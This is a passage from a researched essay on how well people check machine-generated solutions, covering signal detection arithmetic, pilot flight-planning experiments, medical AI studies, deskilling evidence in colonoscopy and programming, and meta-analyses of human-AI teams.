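Suppose two technicians review the same program's diagnoses. An experienced technician catches 60 percent of the wrong diagnoses and rejects 10 percent of the right ones, while an apprentice catches 40 percent and rejects 15 percent. The apprentice misses more wrong diagnoses but also rejects more right ones, so greater trust in the program can't fully explain the difference. In the standard version of signal detection theory, the evidence of an error follows one bell curve for right solutions and another of equal width for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, which is about 1.5 for the experienced technician and 0.8 for the apprentice.

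### Accuracy after filtering

These rates can be combined to give the accuracy of the person and machine together. Let

- *p* be the share of cases in which the machine is right
- *f* be the share of its right answers that the person rejects
- *h* be the share of its wrong answers that the person catches
- *s* be the person's accuracy after rejecting an answer

If the person accepts a right answer, the case ends well. This happens in *p*(1 − *f*) of all cases. The person also rejects *pf* right answers and (1 − *p*)*h* wrong ones, and then solves a share *s* of those problems unaided. Joint accuracy is therefore

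*p*(1 − *f*) + [*pf* + (1 − *p*)*h*]*s*

Subtracting *p*, the machine's own accuracy, leaves (1 − *p*)*hs* − *pf*(1 − *s*). Filtering therefore helps only if

(1 − *p*)*hs* > *pf*(1 − *s*)

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which they replace a right answer with a wrong one. The table gives the results for the two technicians if each solves 70 percent of the problems they take over.

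| Technician | Program's accuracy | Errors repaired per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 90% | 42 | 27 | 91.5% |
| Apprentice | 90% | 28 | 40.5 | 88.75% |
| Experienced | 99% | 4.2 | 29.7 | 96.45% |

With the same skill, the experienced technician improves the results of a program that is right 90 percent of the time but worsens those of one that is right 99 percent of the time. The more accurate program leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. At the rates at which this technician catches errors and rejects right answers, filtering stops being useful once the program's accuracy passes about 93 percent.

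Even by raising their threshold for rejecting answers, a technician of this sensitivity could add almost nothing to the better program's accuracy. At the best threshold in the bell-curve model, they would reject fewer than one right answer in 1,000 and catch about 5 percent of the errors, which would raise accuracy from 99 percent to about 99.01 percent. This calculation counts every mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong diagnosis could start a fire and rejecting a right one usually wastes an hour, the technician should reject more readily.

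The formula also assumes that *s* is the same for every rejected answer, which is unlikely. The problems the machine gets wrong may be harder than average for people too. And if a problem has only one right answer, someone who rejects it can succeed only by returning to it. If the experienced technician never did so, joint accuracy with the 90 percent program would be 0.81 + 0.06 × 0.7 = 85.2 percent instead of 91.5. Rejecting a good answer lowers accuracy much less when a problem has several, as with routes around a storm.

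*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed a similar arrangement, in which an automatic monitor raises an alarm and an operator checks it. In the model, the monitor and the operator each observe the process through a noisy channel, and the two channels are partly correlated. For example, the monitor and the operator may both depend on the same faulty pressure sensor, and the operator can't use that sensor to correct an error it caused.

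Designers usually choose the alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting isn't best for the monitor and operator together, because their joint performance also depends on the operator's workload and strategy. An operator who gets three alarms an hour can investigate each one, but might only glance at the readings if there are 30. They concluded that designers could achieve large gains by adjusting the monitor to the operator's workload. The designer of a program that recommends solutions must similarly choose how strongly the evidence must support a solution before the program displays it.

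People can lose accuracy by rejecting too much of a machine's advice as well as too little. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes a tendency to disregard imperfect aids even when their advice might help. Making users more sceptical could therefore lower the combined accuracy of person and machine.

### Pilots with a flight-planning tool

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied why people accept a bad solution, which rates of acceptance and rejection don't explain. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, they had 30 airline pilots think aloud while replanning flights around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They spent about half of the three-hour session learning the tool.

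The tool displayed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. It could hold up to four routes and calculated the time, distance and remaining fuel for each. The experimenters randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in details such as altitudes and fuel.
- In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them.
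- In the automatic version, the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start, which it had chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

The automatic version was the closest to a prosthesis, but its users could still sketch routes or change the limits. All the pilots worked on the same four flights in the same order.

| Flight | Pilots out of 10 who | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
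|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| | worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Oakland to Joliet | went north, the faster way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| | worked out routes on both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | chose the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | worked out routes on both sides | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
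| | worked out routes on both sides | 6 | 5 | 9 |

On the Portland flight, a line of thunderstorms blocked the planned route, and all 30 pilots flew north of the storms. The computer's route passed fairly close to them, and six of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes stayed farther away. Both choices were reasonable. The pilots who sketched had to choose each leg of the route. To decide whether to turn toward the destination at one navigation point, they zoomed in, saw how close the turn would take them to the forecast storm, and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the others looked at the computer's complete route on a national map and concluded that it was fine.

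Layton and colleagues had predicted that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts. But they hadn't realised that this would affect the Portland flight, and admitted that they had overlooked the same thing as the pilots.

On the Oakland flight, the computer's suggestions helped. Four of the pilots who sketched went south, where the storm looked smaller. Flying south meant headwinds, about 3 percent more fuel and about eight more minutes in the air. Three pilots in this group had never opened the display of winds. The computer included the winds in its calculations, and all ten pilots with the automatic version went north.

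### Accepting a poor route

The experimenters chose the San Antonio flight because the computer's suggestion was poor. Storms were scattered across the route, some reaching 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's limit. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow together. If a pilot relaxed the limits to permit light turbulence and rain, the computer found a better route to the west. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, compared with one of the ten who could only sketch routes.

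This is sometimes called over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong and the person could have known it was. At least one pilot clearly could have known, because he chose the eastern route and then told the experimenters in the debriefing that he preferred the western one.

But Layton and colleagues thought the label was too shallow to guide a designer. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version had worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either other group. Several had created a western route, seen that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. With no other option in mind, they went back to the computer's route without comparing the two as wholes, and gave no sign of having considered how uncertain the weather around that route was. Telling these pilots to trust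 the computer less might not have helped, since they had already looked for something better.

Pilots who solved the problem without suggestions also sometimes chose poorly. The pilot who sketched the eastern route had chosen one navigation point at a time, each to avoid the nearest storm, and never compared east with west. He also planned the beginning of the flight using the forecast display, which showed storms south of Pueblo that weren't there yet. These probably turned him away from the western route. Another pilot who sketched went east around the entire storm system and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required.

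The difference between one poor choice in ten and four in ten has received too much emphasis. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the experiment for NASA, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With groups this small, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.30, so chance could easily produce such a difference. The evidence that the versions changed how pilots worked is stronger. The groups differed significantly in the routes they chose on the Portland flight (p < 0.004) and in how many pilots worked out routes on both sides of the storms on the San Antonio flight (p < 0.022).

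The order of the flights may also have mattered. Before the San Antonio flight, the pilots with the automatic version had seen two good suggestions and no bad ones. This could have made them more willing to accept the next one, but such a run is also realistic for users of a program that is usually right.

The New Orleans flight had no single right answer. The northern route saved about 2 percent in fuel and three minutes, but the isolated storm was moving slowly toward it. A third of the pilots thought the southern route was worth the extra fuel and time. When reasonable experts disagree, an evaluator can't classify a rejection as a mistake or a success, and the formula for joint accuracy doesn't apply. Layton and colleagues concluded that users need the means to create their own alternatives even if the computer offers suggestions.

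In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups and found that a recommendation shown early in a person's own work on a problem can affect how they assess the situation as well as how they evaluate the alternatives. They add that a poor recommendation can strongly influence the person toward a poor decision. This weakens the case for relying on a human reviewer as a safeguard, because the machine's answer can influence the judgement the reviewer is supposed to use to check it.

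### Stating a condition or commanding an action

A machine can also give an early answer to only part of the problem. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compares two displays for pilots whose aircraft are collecting ice. A status display shows the condition of the aircraft, such as ice on the tail, and a command display shows what the pilot should do about it, such as raise the flaps.

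Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated landing approaches. Nine had the status display, nine had the command display, and nine had neither. The experimenters varied whether the information was accurate, when the icing began, whether the pilot was using the autopilot, and whether the type of icing was familiar.

Sarter and Schroeder found that status displays and command displays both improved pilots' performance when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than those without one. The loss was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The researchers suggested that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

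A likely reason is that a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as if its tail were iced. A pilot who follows an instruction can skip that reasoning. But the status display also showed a diagnosis, and pilots who received a wrong one did worse than pilots who had to find the problem themselves. An instrument that gives false information can therefore do harm even if it leaves the choice of action to its user.

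### Wrong suggestions in medicine

Medical experiments give more direct estimates of how often people correct a machine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

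| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience mainly helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions and made little difference when the suggestion was right. The suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70 percent. At that share and the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would get 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8 ≈ 62 percent right, the moderately experienced 64 percent and the very experienced 71 percent. The very experienced would do slightly better than someone who accepted every suggestion, and the other two groups would do worse. There are meta-analyses of how often people using real systems do worse than the system alone.

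These estimates may not apply in ordinary practice. Users would probably lose confidence in a system that was wrong on 30 percent of cases, and radiologists may look harder when a patient's treatment depends on their rating. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI advice about infectious diseases, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings in which clinicians did better. They accepted the machine's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases. Accepting these errors still led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clotting in 10 percent of cases.

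The difficulty of checking an answer probably explains some of the variation. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. The review also cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than without AI.

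Developers of expert systems hoped that explanations would help users filter the systems' solutions. The same review reports that explanations of AI decisions don't consistently reduce uncritical acceptance and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In signal detection terms, an explanation is useful if it raises sensitivity, for example by naming a finding the clinician can look for in the image. If it only makes every answer more convincing, it raises the threshold for rejecting any answer, right or wrong.

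Language models may also remove one of the cues Woods mentioned, that a wrong solution might look odd, because they usually write fluently whether or not they are right. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this fluency makes people more likely to accept errors, but found no study that had tested it directly. A person who approves an assistant's many-step plan also has many more places to look for a mistake.

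### Solving the problem first

If seeing the machine's suggestion early influences a person's judgement, the person could solve the problem before looking at the suggestion. Some physicians already do this, and Woods considered it a plausible strategy. Its value depends on what happens when the person's answer differs from the machine's.

Suppose the experienced technician diagnoses 100 motors before looking at the program's answers. The technician is right 70 percent of the time and the program 90 percent, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 63 motors and both are wrong on 3. Only the program is right on 27, and only the technician on 7. When the answers match, they are almost certainly correct. On the 34 motors where only one of the two is right, the technician has to choose the correct answer more than 27 times, or about 80 percent of the time, to do better than the program.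 If the technician always sides with the program, they will get 90 right, and their own diagnoses will have added nothing.

Independence is a favourable assumption. If the technician learned from the same manual that supplied the program's rules, the two may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all ten of the program's errors fall among the 30 motors that the technician gets wrong. The technician is then never right when the program is wrong, so comparing their answers can't improve on the program's.

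Solving the problem before seeing the machine's solution is most useful when the person can easily tell which solution is better. On the Oakland flight, a pilot who had sketched a southern route could have compared it with the computer's northern route and seen at once that the northern one saved time and fuel. On the San Antonio flight, the decision depended on how two storms might develop, which the tool's figures didn't show. Layton and colleagues didn't test this procedure, because the pilots who sketched routes never received a suggestion afterwards. The blood-bank critic was closer to this procedure because it commented on technologists' own analyses.

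Woods compared the choice between redundant and diverse arrangements to a problem in equipment reliability. A plant with two identical electric pumps has a spare if one wears out, but a power cut will stop both. A steam-driven pump would be a better backup for an electric one because it fails for different reasons. Similarly, a person who repeats the machine's work may be little help when the problem itself is misleading. Woods counted the overuse of redundant arrangements among the errors designers can make.

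In flight planning, a diverse arrangement would use the computer to search thousands of routes and calculate fuel, and the pilot to judge how far to trust the forecast. The request version divided the work in roughly this way, since the pilot set the limits and the computer searched, yet three of its ten users chose the poor route to San Antonio. They could have questioned the forecast, but the task didn't require it. The pilots who sketched the Portland route, however, had to look closely at the storm to choose their next leg.

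Layton and colleagues therefore proposed that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to compare them. To choose between two routes, the pilot would have to look at the weather around both. They also suggested a warning when a route passes too close to a developing storm, and a map that dims every segment with more turbulence than the pilot will accept. They had not tested any of these designs, and cautioned that pilots might fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one the computer had not found.

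## Whether filtering solutions erodes the skill it needs

If judging a solution takes expertise, and people keep their expertise by solving problems, a person who only filters a machine's solutions will gradually get worse at it. Woods raised this possibility in 1985, asking what determines whether the user of a machine expert can develop or keep the necessary expertise. He noted that people learn thinking skills by doing, just as they learn manual skills.

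Losing this skill could cancel the benefit of having a person check the machine. If years of accepting and rejecting diagnoses reduced the experienced motor technician to the apprentice's level, the technician's checks would make the 90-percent-accurate program's results worse instead of better.

Bainbridge had already explained why such skills might fade. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn to devise new strategies only by trying them and seeing whether they work. An operator who follows a computer's advice gets no such practice. Yet operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual then. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, experience that later generations of operators would not have.

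The argument is plausible, but each step is open to question. Someone who works out their own answer before looking at the machine's is still solving problems. People might also learn from a machine's correct answers, as they do from a teacher's. Judging a solution sometimes takes much less skill than producing it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to cut a key can still test whether it opens a lock.

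### Three ways to do worse

A person who works with a decision aid may do worse for different reasons:

- They may lose a skill they once had.
- They may never acquire it.
- They may do worse only while the aid is part of their work, for example because they expect it to notice whatever they miss.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse unaided decisions than the same person would have made without ever having the aid, so it covers skills never acquired as well as skills lost. Suppose an apprentice's unaided accuracy rises from 40 to 55 percent over a year of using a program, but would have risen to 70 percent without it. The apprentice has lost no skill but is 15 points less accurate than they would have been. A researcher who tested the apprentice only before and after that year would record an improvement,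 so a study of learners needs a comparison group without the aid.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. This is less help than a finished diagnosis, because the doctor still searches the bowel and decides what each spot is.

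Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The system was then on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after (p = 0.0089).

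The decline in detection may have had causes other than the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking. The decline was largest at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which could be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

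The results with the AI switched on are another reason for caution. The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the patients they examined with the AI, no better than before they had it. Perhaps they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, but a change in the patients would also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this one contested observational study and notes that two other measures didn't decline significantly. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy is weak evidence against a loss of skill. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same relative fall as in the detection rate, but it varies so much between patients that chance could explain the difference (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas is stronger evidence because it hardly changed. But these are often larger and easier to see, so a small loss of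 vigilance might not affect how many doctors find.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the detection levels in the two countries aren't directly comparable.

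| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, in the months when they also used it | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not studied |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not studied | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not studied | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval runs from about 23 percent, which would be a fall, to about 31 percent, which would be a rise, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. The inexperienced endoscopists kept gaining experience during the study, which lasted more than two years for some of them. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether they would have improved more without AI.

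Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish decline might therefore be a temporary effect of having AI available. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that make this plausible. In one, endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on. In the other, readers of mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected computer support.

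A temporary effect can still harm patients, but it needs a different remedy. An endoscopist who has lost a skill needs retraining, while one who is relying on help that isn't there may only need a reminder that the AI is off. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct evidence of clinical deskilling apart from the Polish study, which Budzyń and colleagues themselves later described as a source of hypotheses.

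### Programmers who never learn

Evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill is firmer, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

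The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most when checking a machine's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

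More than half of these programmers had been coding for at least seven years, so general experience doesn't guarantee that someone will learn a new tool while an AI operates it. But the quiz came right after one short session, and the programmers who used the assistant might have caught up or fallen further behind on their next project.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something closer to filtering. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some worked with an agent that edited their code and let them accept or reject the changes. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent produced more accurate programs but understood them much less well, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

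The students then had to add features to their games without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, because they started from a better program. But among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Good work by a machine can therefore hide its user's poor understanding for at least one more task.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a much more familiar skill. In the second experiment, adults practised 11 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then attempted three more after the assistant was removed without warning. The AI group solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the others (p = 0.019). The first experiment found a larger gap, 57 percent against 74, but its screening method probably left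 more weak participants in the AI group.

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make anyone forget fractions. The participants with AI had practised less, and in the first experiment they also skipped more of the final problems. There was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer, so some of the gap may reflect people being less willing to try once the help was gone. That reluctance might not last, or might not appear in a job with real consequences.

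### Taking answers or asking for explanations

In all three experiments, some people used AI without doing noticeably worse. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and grouped those who had the assistant by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
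| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Programmers who kept asking the assistant to check or repair their work scored lowest. This complicates the case for critics, since a person who gets comments on their own solution may ask the machine to make the corrections. The blood-bank technologists, however, had to act on their critic's comments themselves.

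These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who said they used AI mainly for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints. The groups had done about equally well on a short pretest. But participants who had the assistant and chose not to use it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for people who were never offered it. Neither group had any help from AI, so the people who declined it must have differed in some way that the pretest missed, and the people who asked for hints may have too.

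Better evidence comes from an experiment that assigned students to different ways of using AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes how Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school students a chatbot that would supply answers to mathematics problems, and gave others an AI tutor that guided them toward a solution. Compared with ordinary practice, scores during practice rose by 48 percent with the chatbot and 127 percent with the tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI, but those who had used the tutor did not.

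The tutor prevented a loss of skill but improved students' skills no more than ordinary practice did. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes this as the general pattern so far for assistants that hold back answers, which can protect people's unaided performance but haven't yet raised it above that of people without AI.

Careful filtering also seems better than careless filtering, but not as good as doing the work. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the seven students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time got 78 percent of the comprehension questions right, while the six who accepted them automatically got 62 percent. The careful students already knew more about web programming. Even so, they understood their programs less well than the average student who had worked with the chatbot.

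These researchers all measured how well people worked or understood a task without AI. None tested whether months of filtering a machine's solutions made people worse at catching its mistakes. The quiz questions on finding errors come closest, but a programmer who can't find a bug in a quiz might still notice when an AI-written program gives the wrong result.

### Skills that can safely lapse

People have long given up skills that machines took over, often with no harm. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists who put less effort into spotting polyps can put more into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable, faulty or misleading.

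Surgery offers an example of a skill that lapsed. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted by Tanner (2026) in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Over 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening it, so the old skill became less necessary. Until then, a patient with a serious complication still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen.

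A skill can therefore lapse safely if nobody needs it to notice or handle a failure. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward solution where stopping a process is simple and cheap. She also wanted automatic systems to fail in ways people would notice. Shutdown suits the factory's conveyor, but a person or a machine must be able to keep an aircraft flying.

A nurse who uses a calculator can forget long division but still needs to recognise a plausible dose. Someone who filters a machine's solutions needs the same kind of judgement for as long as the organisation relies on them to catch errors. If the machine becomes so reliable that nobody needs to check it, the skill can lapse, but the organisation should then stop counting the person's approval as a safeguard.

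People who need the skill can practise it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or training them on a simulator. She pointed out that operators of the most successful automatic systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it.

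Practising without AI on real patients can put them at risk. At the Norwegian rates, inexperienced endoscopists would find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in about 40 of every 100 patients with AI and 32 without it, so they may do better to practise on a simulator. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they could work unaided with little apparent harm to their patients.

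## Whether person and machine together do better than the machine alone

People who have kept all their skill may still not improve on the machine they are checking. Woods wanted a person and a machine to do better together than either could alone, but in 1985 he predicted that this would usually not happen when a machine expert offered finished solutions. He thought the two together were unlikely to beat the machine alone and might even do worse. He could cite a mathematical model by Robinson and Sorkin but very little data.

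To test the prediction, a researcher has to measure the person alone, the machine alone and both together on the same task. Researchers have now run enough of these experiments for meta-analyses, which combine the results statistically.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

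| Person and AI together, compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| the person alone | +0.64 |
| the better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| the better of the two alone, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| the better of the two alone, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| the person alone, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| the AI alone, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

People usually did better with the AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the stronger of them alone. The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although the two kinds of task differed significantly (p = 0.006).

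These results mostly concern solution filters. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The meta-analysis therefore supports Woods's prediction about prostheses but hardly tests the claim that instruments do better.

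Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone again 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

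The two tasks also show why combining people with AI can be a good policy even when the average effect is negative. An organisation with equal numbers of both tasks would get 73 percent right by always using the AI, 68 percent by always using people, and 79.5 percent by always combining them. Using the AI alone for reviews and the combination for birds would do best, at 81.5 percent. But the organisation could choose that arrangement only if it had measured the AI, the people and the combination on each task.

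### Experiments with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis did not use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI. The researchers had AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers, then checked samples of the agents' work. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

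Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains significant. The agents used only peer-reviewed papers, so the results don't cover the newest models.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The rest can show that people did better with the AI than without it, but not that the two together did better than the AI alone. This is almost the reverse of the problem in the 1980s, when developers tested programs like MYCIN alone but not with their users.

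Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better of the two alone). This fits Woods's preference for diverse arrangements over redundant ones. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers regard the result as a hypothesis for future experiments.

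A person who decides last can sometimes improve on the machine. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on ordering stock in which a conventional algorithm passed its output to a language model, and a person then made the final decision. This arrangement scored 0.534. The better of the two versions that left out either the language model or the person scored 0.484. The gain of about 10 percent is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). One possible reason is that people who order stock repeatedly can see how much sells and learn when the machine's suggestions are poor. Someone who classifies unrelated pictures may not get this feedback.

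### Mistakes that a person could correct

A person can correct a machine only if the two make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often their mistakes differ when people oversee AI. On 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive, groups of three people recruited online were right 62.5 percent of the time when they voted, and an AI model was right 65.3 percent of the time.

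The AI answered 65.3 percent of the questions correctly, and the people were right on another 12.7 percent that the AI got wrong. Someone who always knew which answer to choose would therefore get 78 percent right. Nobody could achieve this in practice, because some of the people's correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which can't be reliably picked out. But even a third of the 12.7-point gain would be worth having.

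Shi and colleagues tried to get some of this gain with rules that chose between the two answers, such as taking the more confident one. They tested 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and answer sources. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

The researchers also tried helping people before they answered. In one version, people saw the AI's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 percent. But on the questions that the AI got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. This meant they could correct the AI on only about 7 percent of all questions, down from nearly 13 percent. Their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans that were spelled out in detail also fell, from 89.7 to 81.2 percent.

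The AI sometimes ranked a wrong answer first and listed the right one lower down. On two sets of questions where this happened, people who picked an answer from the list chose the right one only 11 and 16 percent of the time, even though they couldn't see the ranking. This is discouraging for Layton and colleagues' proposal that a flight-planning computer should display several good routes and let the pilot compare them. But pilots know far more about flying than these people knew about their questions, and the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that were hard for AI. The researchers also caution that comparing people with and without help doesn't establish cause and effect.

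Replacing the human checker with a second AI model would have lowered the best achievable accuracy in this study. A perfect choice between two AI models would have been right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 or 79 percent for a perfect choice between a model and people. The two models tended to fail on the same questions.

### Routine work and breakdowns

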